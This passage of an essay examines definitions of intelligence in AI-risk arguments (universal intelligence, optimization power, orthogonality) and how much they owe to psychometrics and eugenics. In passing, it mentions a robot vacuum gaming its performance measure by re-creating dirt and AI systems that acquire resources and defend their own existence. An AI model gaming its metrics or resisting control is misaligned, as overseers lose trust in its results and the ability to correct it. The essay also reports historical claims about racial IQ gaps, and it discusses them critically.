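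The word "expect" means that a rational action can still turn out badly. In their example, a man sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner and crushes him. He acted rationally, because crossing was sensible on the evidence he had. A pedestrian protected by a steel cage would have been more successful, but no more rational.

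Unlike a utility function, the performance measure comes from outside the agent. Russell and Norvig consider asking agents how satisfied they are, but some agents cannot answer and others deceive themselves, like people who fail to get something and then decide they never wanted it. Observers therefore set the standard. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the standard might be the amount of dirt collected in an eight-hour shift, and the robot need not contain any representation of that goal. Russell and Norvig warn that you often get what you ask for, since a clever robot could score well by bringing in dirt and cleaning it up again.

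An outside standard makes it possible to compare two vacuum cleaners on the same floor, though Ana's expected utility of 0.6 cannot be compared with Ben's, so the textbook refers to a "degree of success". Because the comparison covers only one task, it doesn't show whether the better vacuum cleaner is more intelligent than a chess program.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would cover every task at once. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, which they distilled from a collection of earlier ones, many of them by psychologists: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn it into a formula:

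Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It sends the agent observations and also a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
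- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their environments is a guessing game. Two coins are tossed, and before they land the player guesses how many heads there will be. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the time, while always guessing none or always guessing two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

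The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. If there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A generalist whose expected reward is 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. A specialist whose expected reward is 0.2 in the simple environment and the maximum of 1 in the complex one scores 0.2/8 + 1/32, or about 0.056, which is about half the generalist's score.

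Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, below a very basic learning program. The learning program keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and mostly repeats them. Deep Blue can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. AIXI has the highest score. It is a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected reward over all possible environments. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter suggest that the human brain is so specialised for processing information from the human senses that its universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

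They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Dominitz and Manski reply that they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also point out that the formula is a standard expected-utility calculation from decision theory, with the weights in place of an agent's subjective probabilities.

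But the formula differs from decision theory in whose goal counts. Each environment determines what earns a reward, and the agent has to find out what that is and collect the reward. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty and tries to lose the coin game could do very well by his own standards and score close to zero. Universal intelligence therefore measures how well an agent can pursue a huge range of goals set from outside, not how well it gets what it wants.

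### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure goes back to using the agent's own preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those that rank at least as high as the outcome it actually got. The smaller that number is as a fraction of the total, the less likely the agent was to do so well by chance. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the total to that number.

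If an agent reaches the fourth-best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes by its own ranking, 4 outcomes are at least that good, so it scores log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits. It would score 10 bits for reaching the best outcome, 1 bit for the 512th-best, and 0 for the worst. Each additional bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one reached.

An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants must infer it from behaviour. Yudkowsky suggests using part of the evidence to infer the agent's preferences and another part to infer its power, then checking whether the two together predict what happens next. If they don't, there is no point in treating the thing as an agent, just as there is no need to suppose that a coin wants heads to explain why it always lands that way.

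Yudkowsky's measure sets its zero point at chance, so a machine gets credit for everything it does better than random selection. He contrasts this with the usual practice of judging a solution by whether a human would find it obvious. People who judge this way tend to give a machine no credit until it does something they would find hard, even though a chimpanzee might struggle to find a solution that looks trivial to us.

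However, a good result can come from things other than ability. A person who wins a one-in-a-million lottery has hit a target worth about 20 bits by luck. Repeated trials would expose the luck, but they would not answer a question that the economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment on the post. He asked how this account distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Suppose 1,024 houses are for sale. A billionaire buys her first choice, which is a 10-bit result. A nurse who is just as good at searching can afford only his 64th choice, which is a 4-bit result. Francis Galton made a similar mistake when he took the success of eminent families as evidence of inherited ability. Measuring intelligence only by results would repeat his mistake.

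Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and replied that he did not equate it with the number of bits in any one domain. "Cross-domain" excludes the specialist. "Efficient" means comparing the result with the resources used, so the billionaire's money counts against her. Legg and Hutter reject this comparison. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The two approaches can therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders. If one program solves slightly more problems than another but uses a thousand times as much computing power, Legg and Hutter's measure ranks it higher and Yudkowsky's probably does not.

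Both also depend on the choice of starting point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Without this default, nobody could tell how surprising a result is. Yudkowsky needs his count of equally likely outcomes for the same reason.

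### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use less mathematics in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Torres attacked. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, they count anything as intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome.

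Predictions can be scored objectively, but the scoring rule has to reward honest forecasts. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue, and her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, an honest forecast will average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Claiming to be 100% sure would average 0.8, so this rule rewards overconfidence. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes this. An honest 80% then averages about −0.50, an exaggerated 90% averages about −0.54, and a claim of certainty risks a score of minus infinity. Because there is only one reality to predict, two good forecasters with the same information should make similar forecasts.

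Steering is different, because two agents can be equally good at it and want to go to different places. Generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. If Alice hates pineapple pizza and Bob likes it, then getting one is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter and cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in support. In their version, an efficient agent must behave as if it had both probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. The part about beliefs comes from Savage, since von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but both theorems leave the utility function free.

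They end the discussion by telling readers not to think of AI as "artificial book smarts". Their examples of partial intelligence include the stock market and the chess program Stockfish. The stock market predicts company share prices better than almost any individual, yet nobody could give it an IQ test. Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate whatever a human opponent does.

One complaint about the book is that "prediction" and "steering" are too vague to define intelligence and only describe what computers already do. The charge of vagueness is partly right. The supplement contains a precise rule for scoring predictions, but no equivalent for steering and no way to combine the two, so it can't be used to determine whether Stockfish is more intelligent than the stock market. The second charge is weaker, because people predicted and steered long before computers existed, and a calculator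 does very little of either. The account may be precise enough to support the claim that a machine which predicts and steers much better than we do would be dangerous, but ranking all minds would require a more precise one.

### The orthogonality thesis

If the definition allows any goal, intelligence and goals can vary independently. When an agent that is very good at getting what it wants is given a new utility function and nothing else changes, its beliefs are as accurate as before and it is as good at comparing plans, so it pursues the new goal with about the same skill. By the goal-achievement definition, it is about as intelligent as it was. Since the axioms allow any utility function, the same argument applies to nearly any goal and any level of skill. It leads to the conclusion that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality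 thesis.

The word "almost" allows for exceptions. A mind too simple to understand what a prime number is cannot have the goal of finding the largest known one, and an agent whose goal is to become stupid will not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. Learning which goals developers will actually give their systems would require studying training methods.

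AI researchers had been working in the spirit of the thesis for decades. Writing for Edge, Russell describes the field's aim as maximising the expectation of a given utility function, with the choice of function left to others. Russell thinks this is what makes capable machines dangerous, because people are bad at specifying what they want completely and correctly. A machine that pursues the wrong objective becomes more harmful as it gets better at pursuing it.

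The thesis does depend on the definition. A standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is overwhelmingly able to turn matter into paperclips and has no other aim. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on a public debate about AI risk, concedes that in everyday English one could reasonably deny that such a thing is intelligent. It proposes dropping the word. Russell was talking about machines that can flexibly influence the future, and Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts the risk argument, was talking about being friendly or helpful. Both things exist, and a machine could have the first without the second, however "intelligent" is defined.

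Others reject the separation of goals from intelligence. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, says that Legg and Hutter's definition implicitly endorses the orthogonality thesis, and offers an alternative in which a system's body and surroundings already imply a set of goals. A fish's body is suited to what fish do, so on this view it makes little sense to ask how intelligent the fish would be with a banker's goals. This is reasonable for animals but less convincing for software, since an engineer can reverse a chess program's objective by changing a sign, and the program will then play to lose as skilfully as it once played to win.

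Bennett's reading of Legg and Hutter also needs a qualification, because their formula gives a high score only to agents that pursue the rewards on offer. A paperclip maximiser that ignored those rewards would score low. The thesis follows more directly from decision theory, which leaves the utility function free, together with a measure like Yudkowsky's that scores each agent by its own preferences.

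### Where the ranking comes in

The critics object to ranking minds, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are not the part of the definition that ranks them. The axioms only separate agents with coherent preferences from agents without them, and all coherent agents pass equally. A prisoner who can do almost nothing about her situation may satisfy axioms that a president violates.

The utilities cannot be used to rank people either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two people can have the same preferences over every lottery and still differ in how much they care. One may love Cardiff, while the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. So it is meaningless to say that Ana obtained more utility than Ben, and the comparison cannot show that she is more intelligent.

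Dominitz and Manski come to a similar conclusion from economics. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty, such as maximising expected utility or picking the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The theory does not treat users of one rule as more intelligent than users of another. To give intelligence a place in decision theory, the two economists have to add something, and they choose the ability to judge realistically which states of the world are possible. They argue that faster calculation does not count as intelligence, because an abacus is not more intelligent than its owner.

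The table shows what each account adds.

| Account | Whose goal counts | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms | The agent's own | Coherent preferences with incoherent ones |
| Rational agent | An outside observer's | Agents on one task |
| Universal intelligence | Each environment's | Any two agents, on a single scale |
| Optimization power | The agent's own | Outcomes, in bits, even between agents with opposite goals |
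| Prediction and steering | The agent's own | Predictions precisely, steering only loosely |

Universal intelligence provides the first general ranking of agents. Legg and Hutter present this as an advantage because it lets researchers compare different learning algorithms directly. Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, puts agents with different desires on a common scale, which utilities cannot do. If Ana gets her best outcome out of 1,024 and Ben gets his 512th best, she has achieved 10 bits and he has achieved 1, regardless of how much either of them cares. Ranking minds this way also requires averaging over many domains and accounting for resources, and Yudkowsky intended both.

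This weakens the simplest version of the defence. AI theorists took the unrestricted choice of goal and the rule of maximising expected utility from decision theory, but they added the ranking of minds themselves. Pointing out that the rest came from von Neumann therefore does not answer someone who objects to the ranking.

The ranking is also optional. Bennett calls one system more adaptable than another only if it can complete every task the other can, and more. Under this rule, neither a chess program nor a search engine ranks above the other, because each can do things the other can't. Russell, who defines intelligence by the achievement of objectives, uses similar examples to argue that a single scale is "completely inapplicable" to AI. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse. But he adds that such a scale "has some relevance for humans",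 which is awkward for the defence because eugenicists ranked humans.

### The defence in full

The defence is more persuasive without the claim that every part of the definition came from decision theory.

Proponents of the AI risk argument took their idea of capability from the study of rational choice, a tradition that extends from Arnauld and Bernoulli to von Neumann and Morgenstern and does not include Galton, Spearman or Terman. Dominitz and Manski, who have no stake in the dispute over eugenics, write that as far as they know, psychological research on intelligence has never used the framework of decision theory. AI theorists later added a ranking to compare algorithms, and they built it from probability and the theory of computation.

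The content also differs. IQ and *g* come from comparing people with one another, while universal intelligence and optimization power would be defined even for an agent alone in the universe. These two definitions don't refer to heredity, race or schooling, and people can use them without believing that IQ tests measure anything real. Yudkowsky could have written the same formula without the work of Binet and Terman.

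Finally, the definition rules out the inference that eugenicists most needed, that being more able makes someone better. It allows an agent to have any goal, so a high score does not indicate whether the agent's aims are good. People who use the definition in arguments about AI risk do not admire the agent at the top of the scale, and want to stop anyone from building it.

This is a strong reply to the objection from origin, although its first step has a complication. Russell's history of rational choice begins with Aristotle, who also appears in Cave's history of the belief that the intelligent should rule. A defender can answer that these doctrines are separate, since a person can accept Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means while rejecting everything he wrote about natural hierarchy, including who should be a slave.

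This defence against Gebru and Torres is reconstructed from definitions that Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for other purposes. Russell wanted to explain why machines with fixed objectives are dangerous, and he published his essay two years before the TESCREAL paper. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote after it, but they warn against "book smarts" to keep readers from underestimating what an AI could do, not to answer a charge about eugenics.

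Legg and Hutter come closest. Near the start of their 2007 paper, they mention the disputes over whether men are more intelligent than women, or white people than black people, and explain that these become heated because they concern how we "measure and value humans". They then describe the debate about machine intelligence as "somewhat disconnected" from these disputes, but only in passing and without arguing for it. A few pages later, they turn to psychologists for their own definition.

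## How much psychometrics the AGI definitions contain

The defence from decision theory includes the historical claim that people who argue about dangerous AI did not take their idea of intelligence from the measurement of human minds. Checking this claim requires examining each definition separately. Psychometrics might supply all of a definition's content, only an analogy, some examples that an author consulted before writing something else, or nothing.

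### Legg and Hutter's survey

Before defining machine intelligence, Legg and Hutter review human intelligence testing, including Spearman's *g*, and quote ten definitions of human intelligence. These include Binet's remark about the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances and a definition by the psychologist David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests. Wechsler described intelligence as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment.

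Legg and Hutter looked for what descriptions of intelligence have in common. They found that these describe an individual that interacts with its surroundings, has a goal, and often faces new situations. They summarised this as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula uses rewards, probabilities and program lengths, and contains no test scores, factors or correlations.

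Legg and Hutter drew partly on examples from psychologists, including Binet and Wechsler, though an economist could have reached much the same summary from the theory of choice. A defender can therefore correctly say that the definition doesn't depend on IQ testing, but not that it had no contact with psychology.

The psychologists' own definitions are often not very psychometric either. Wechsler's would make sense to someone who had never seen an IQ test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that "intelligence is what the tests test", and explain his worry that testers had set aside most of the word's meaning in favour of whatever they could measure. Legg and Hutter borrowed from the meaning that testers had set aside.

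### The book that named AGI

In 2002 Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about powerful, broadly capable AI and could not think of a title. According to Goertzel, Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997 in an article on future technology and its risks, but Goertzel learned of this only later.)

The word "general" recalls Spearman's "general intelligence", but Goertzel and Pennachin contrast it with "narrow" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). A narrow program plays chess or diagnoses diseases, and a general one can solve many kinds of problem and learn to solve new ones. Unlike Spearman's term, which describes a pattern across many people, theirs describes the range of a single system.

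They discuss *g* in a short passage on psychology. They call it the classic measure of intelligence but "quite controversial", and add that many psychologists doubt whether any IQ test measures human intelligence in a general way. They give more space to Howard Gardner, who divides intelligence into linguistic, musical, bodily and other kinds, and to Robert Sternberg, who stresses learning from experience and coping with particular contexts. They use these ideas to list what an AGI should be able to do, such as learn from teachers and improve at unfamiliar kinds of problem, but concede that the list may be too human-centered.

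Their reference for *g* is a 1996 book by Christopher Brand, which the publisher withdrew because of Brand's views on race. But they don't build on it. Their own definition, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", comes from Goertzel's earlier work and is a variant of one they found in a treatise on robotics.

They also reject IQ tests for software as "dubious". They argue that the tests work fairly well within one culture and much worse across cultures, and that AI programs may differ from one another as much as animal species do. A program that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests, although it could do nothing else. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it recognised a few common question formats, such as "7, 10, 13, 16, ?".

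Legg suggested calling the ability to achieve goals "cybernance" to avoid the ambiguities of the word "intelligence". If that term had been widely adopted, Cave's worry about what listeners hear in "intelligence" would have had much less force.

One chapter of the book relies more on psychometrics. Its author, the AI developer Peter Voss, also defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. But he acknowledges that the idea of general intelligence is controversial, and says that he will take the existence of such abilities as given. His only reference at that point is a 1998 article on the general intelligence factor by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. Later he complains that disputes in psychology, "such as those stoked by *The Bell Curve*", have made general intelligence an unpopular or even taboo subject for AI researchers. (Legg co-wrote another part of the chapter, but not this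 one.)

The complaint makes sense only if Voss thought that AGI researchers and psychometricians were studying closely related things. For him, psychometrics supplied evidence that general ability exists. He didn't need that evidence, because elsewhere in the chapter he argues more simply that a general ability to learn must be possible, since humans can learn almost any specialised skill. That argument would hold even if scores on different mental tests were completely uncorrelated.

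### A definition from the dispute over *The Bell Curve*

Gottfredson's work reappeared much more prominently in 2023, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. In that paper, Microsoft researchers argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed a form of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that they pointed to its success on novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. In *Linda Gottfredson* (2023), a note about the Southern Poverty Law Center's page on her, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason pointed out that she wrote the definition of intelligence the Microsoft paper builds on.

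The definition comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, at the height of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. This is the first of 25 numbered conclusions, which Gottfredson presented as the mainstream view among researchers.

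Several of the other conclusions concern race. Gottfredson and her co-signatories put the average IQ of white Americans at about 100 and that of Black Americans at about 85, with Hispanic Americans in between and Jews and East Asians somewhat above whites. They denied that the tests were biased against native-born, English-speaking Americans, and saw no persuasive evidence that the gaps were closing. They wrote that there was no definitive answer as to what caused the gaps, and that most experts thought environment mattered "but that genetics could be involved too". They added that research can't dictate policy because it can't determine our goals.

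The signatories included Arthur Jensen, as well as Richard Lynn and J. Philippe Rushton, who both argued for inborn racial differences in intelligence. Gottfredson later reported that she had invited 131 academics, none of whom could revise the text. By the deadline, 52 had signed and 48 had declined. Only seven of the 48 said that the statement did not represent the mainstream. Another 11 said that they did not know enough to judge, and 30 gave other reasons, such as disliking the format or fearing for their funding. The replies show less open dissent than the number of refusals suggests, but they are weak evidence of a consensus because Gottfredson chose whom to invite.

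The Microsoft paper took the content of its definition from psychometrics. This is probably the critics' best example, because it connects a famous claim about AGI to a document written in response to criticism of *The Bell Curve*. But someone can agree with the borrowed sentence that intelligence includes planning and reasoning while rejecting everything the document's signatories wrote about race, and GPT-4's success at a coding problem is no evidence about any human group. Legg and Hutter had also included the sentence in a collection of definitions published in 2007. Borrowing it shows at least that the researchers were careless about their source, but not that they agreed with the document's other 24 conclusions.

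In her next sentence, Gottfredson wrote that intelligence is "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts". Yudkowsky and Soares also warn readers against "book smarts". Psychometricians say the same thing about IQ, so defenders who quote this warning would not show that AI risk writers mean something else. The difference is that Gottfredson also claimed that intelligence tests measure this broader capability well, and the goal-achievement definition does not include that claim.

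### Borrowing the methods

Other AI researchers have borrowed psychologists' methods instead of their definitions. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. Chollet then follows psychometric practice in designing a test. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles resemble those in some IQ tests, but Chollet wrote new ones so that developers could not prepare a program for them in advance.

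Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace part of Chollet's inspiration to *g*. They object that he takes for granted a range of tasks that "fit within the human experience", which brings in unexamined assumptions about which abilities matter. They describe his approach fairly, though he argues openly for a human frame of reference. His definition, unlike his test, could apply to a being whose tasks were nothing like ours.

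In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues went further and looked for a *g* factor in machines by applying factor analysis to the results of experiments on AI systems. This idea comes entirely from psychometrics, so the old criticism of factor analysis also applies to the machines' scores.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework that Legg co-wrote, borrows from psychometrics less obviously. It grades systems by how many different tasks they can do and how well they do them. It doesn't use IQ or *g*, but it expresses how well a system does as a percentile of human performance. Modern IQ scores similarly rank a person within a population. An IQ of 115, for example, means that a person did better than about 84% of the reference population.

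### Scoring AGI by a model of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) gives the most thoroughly psychometric definition, which is an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers developed this model of human mental abilities from more than a century of factor analysis. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as working memory, and divides each of these into narrower ones.

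Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the model into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each. Evaluators give an AI system tasks like those in human test batteries, and a total of 100 points counts as AGI. One reasoning task is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to infer the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" after each card, and adjust when the rule changes. GPT-5 got no credit for this kind of adaptation but full marks for deduction.

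| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have surpassed both of these, so the scores illustrate the method rather than what AI can do today.

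Everything in this definition except the phrase about a well-educated adult comes from psychometrics. Kevin McGrew, one of its authors, is a psychometrician who helped develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. The paper compares overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine and cites Jensen for the comparison. Cattell and Carroll both signed Gottfredson's statement. The model classifies abilities and makes no claim about races, so these connections matter more to the objection from origin than to the accuracy of the scores.

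Even this definition does not use *g*. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores with weights they chose themselves, rather than looking for a common factor behind them. They admit that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

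Replying in *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls the framework a major improvement on narrower tests but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would get nine points for speed, even though it could retain nothing from one session to the next. This is a good objection to using the total score to measure progress, but it doesn't affect the definition of AGI, because a system needs full marks on every ability to reach 100, however the abilities are weighted.

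A harder problem is whether the tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. People who are good at repeating a string of digits tend to do other things well too, so the test is informative about them. Storing digits is trivial for a computer and is little evidence of its other abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this problem an open question that the model's long record of testing on humans cannot answer. It also separates the theory, which psychologists developed for their own purposes, from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI.

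Training data makes the problem worse. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes two hypothetical AI agents, only one of them trained on material related to an IQ test. That agent may score higher on the test even if the other is better at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to detect this, which helps when a system has memorised answers but not when it has practised that type of question thousands of times.

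The general knowledge questions cover the Congress of Vienna, the US civil rights movement and the name of the American president. The authors acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. The US Army's tests in the First World War had a similar flaw, which put recent immigrants at a disadvantage. No AI system suffers from a low score as those immigrants did, but a system trained mainly on Chinese or Hindi texts could look further from AGI than an equally capable one trained mainly on English.

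### Bostrom and Alexander

Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure AGI. Writers who argue that AI could be catastrophic usually have a different purpose, and may need little psychometrics. Nick Bostrom's account of machines in *Superintelligence* (2014) uses none. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Bostrom does not think a machine needs "general" intelligence to match or surpass humans. He leaves open which abilities it would have and how they would fit together, and asks only how well it could achieve results. He also compares machines with firms, academic communities and the combined problem-solving capacity of humanity, none of which could take an IQ test.

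However, Bostrom uses IQ in the same book when he discusses people. He considers raising human intelligence as another possible route to superintelligence, and estimates how many IQ points selecting among embryos could add. His argument about machines doesn't depend on this passage, but a critic can reasonably say that the psychometric and non-psychometric ideas of intelligence were less separate in his thinking than the defence suggests.

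Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and Rationalist blogger, made the connection with *g* openly in 2023. He was answering the charge that people who fear an intelligence explosion are Platonists, who treat intelligence as an ideal thing that exists apart from particular skills. Alexander replied that intelligence is real in the same way as physical strength. People who are strong by one measure tend to be strong by others, so it is useful to call one person stronger than another even though there are many kinds of strength. Scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, are also related. Their correlation is 0.72, so either score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. He thought a similar concept would be useful for AI, because larger models trained on more data had improved at many things at once.

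One reply to Alexander used the example of a "football quotient" that combines scores for dribbling, shooting and so on. This number would summarize human players' ability fairly well. But GPT-4 would probably do very well on a written test of the rules and could not kick a ball, while a trained monkey might kick the ball but fail the test. According to this reply, *g* exists in people largely because nearly all of us have the same basic abilities, including sight, language and a working long-term memory. AI systems can lack any of these, so it makes little sense to ask whether a language model is smarter than a self-driving car.

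The evidence so far fits both views. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that abilities go together across language models, and that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tend to have more general ability. This supports Alexander on language models, but these models are built in similar ways, so anyone who thinks that *g* depends on shared equipment would expect the same result. Ilić and Gignac also ask in their subtitle whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much the models have learned.

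Alexander uses psychometrics as an analogy to help argue that "more intelligent" can be a meaningful phrase, but we can't infer from correlations between test scores what a machine could do to people trying to stop it.

### How far "non-psychometric" is true

Only some AGI definitions are non-psychometric. These include OpenAI's, which is about economically valuable work, and Wozniak's coffee test. The definitions by Legg and Hutter and by Goertzel and Pennachin are mostly non-psychometric, because both pairs consulted psychologists but built their definitions from other materials. The Microsoft paper's definition does draw on psychometrics, as does the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, who present the connection as a strength.

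How much psychometrics a definition contains seems to depend on what the definition is for. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence, so a researcher who wants to know how close a real system is to AGI needs a test they can run, and psychologists have been writing tests for more than a century. In 2007 Goertzel and Pennachin preferred "AGI" to "human-level intelligence", partly because they found it hard to define human level for a system unlike a human. By 2025, with systems available to test, Hendrycks and colleagues had made a human adult the standard.

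"Non-psychometric" is much more accurate as a description of AI risk arguments, although the two groups overlap. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the most psychometric definition of AGI, directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction. But he and his co-authors do not use the AGI score to say which systems would be dangerous. They list other kinds of AI separately and define them by what they can do, such as engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure, or acquire resources and defend their own existence. They write that some of these could arrive before AGI. A system could therefore be catastrophic with a score well below 100, and the argument that it is dangerous would not involve the score.

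The defence should therefore claim only that the idea of capability in AI risk arguments does not depend on psychometrics, even though some people who make those arguments use psychometrics for other purposes. Ideas from outside psychometrics can also have links to eugenicists. John Maynard Keynes, whose work on probability prompted Frank Ramsey's early sketch of decision theory, was a director of the British Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944.

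## What the origin of a concept can prove

Few people would give up probability theory if they learned that Keynes helped run a eugenics society. Critics who trace AGI to Galton and defenders who trace it to von Neumann both need to explain why origins matter more for AGI than for probability theory.

### The genetic fallacy

Judging an idea merely by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. "Genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes. The American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. Srinivasan (2019) points out in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that they described two mistakes. One is to assume that whatever is logically simplest also came first, as early modern philosophers did when they deduced how the first people must have founded governments. The other is to use the history of a science, art or institution in place of an analysis of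 its structure.

A critic who stops at Galton, without examining what a given definition of AGI contains, substitutes history for analysis. Defenders are more likely to confuse logical order with historical order. A definition that can be derived from decision theory need not have originated there. Universal intelligence can be derived by starting with von Neumann's axioms and adding a performance measure, but Legg and Hutter began with informal definitions, many of them by psychologists, and wrote their formula afterwards.

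In a 1938 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a theory) from the context of justification (whether there is good reason to accept it). Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, reports widespread agreement since then that the distinction matters. Reichenbach apparently had a political motive. The Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan adds that if Reichenbach was right, his motive has no philosophical interest.

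Bad people can also discover true things. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, reports that researchers in Nazi Germany found that smoking harms bystanders and coined the term "passive smoking". When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry argued against them by bringing up the Nazis. The argument was worthless because there was plenty of independent evidence of the harm.

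### When an origin is evidence

Some reasoning from origins is sound. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of someone who believes a cat is on a mat because they see it there from a few feet away in daylight. Beliefs formed this way are nearly always true, so this one probably is too.

A bad origin seldom shows that a belief is false. A magic eight-ball is a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, so it is right about half the time. If you learn that a friend got an answer from one, you have no more reason to reject the answer than to accept it. A method counts against its answer only if it is wrong more often than right, as when a teenager always believes the opposite of what his parents believe.

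A bad origin can take away a reason for believing something. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought that people gave the gods human bodies because they were human themselves, and that horses would paint gods that looked like horses. His explanation accounts for the belief whether or not the gods look human, so if he was right, the popularity of the belief is no evidence for it.

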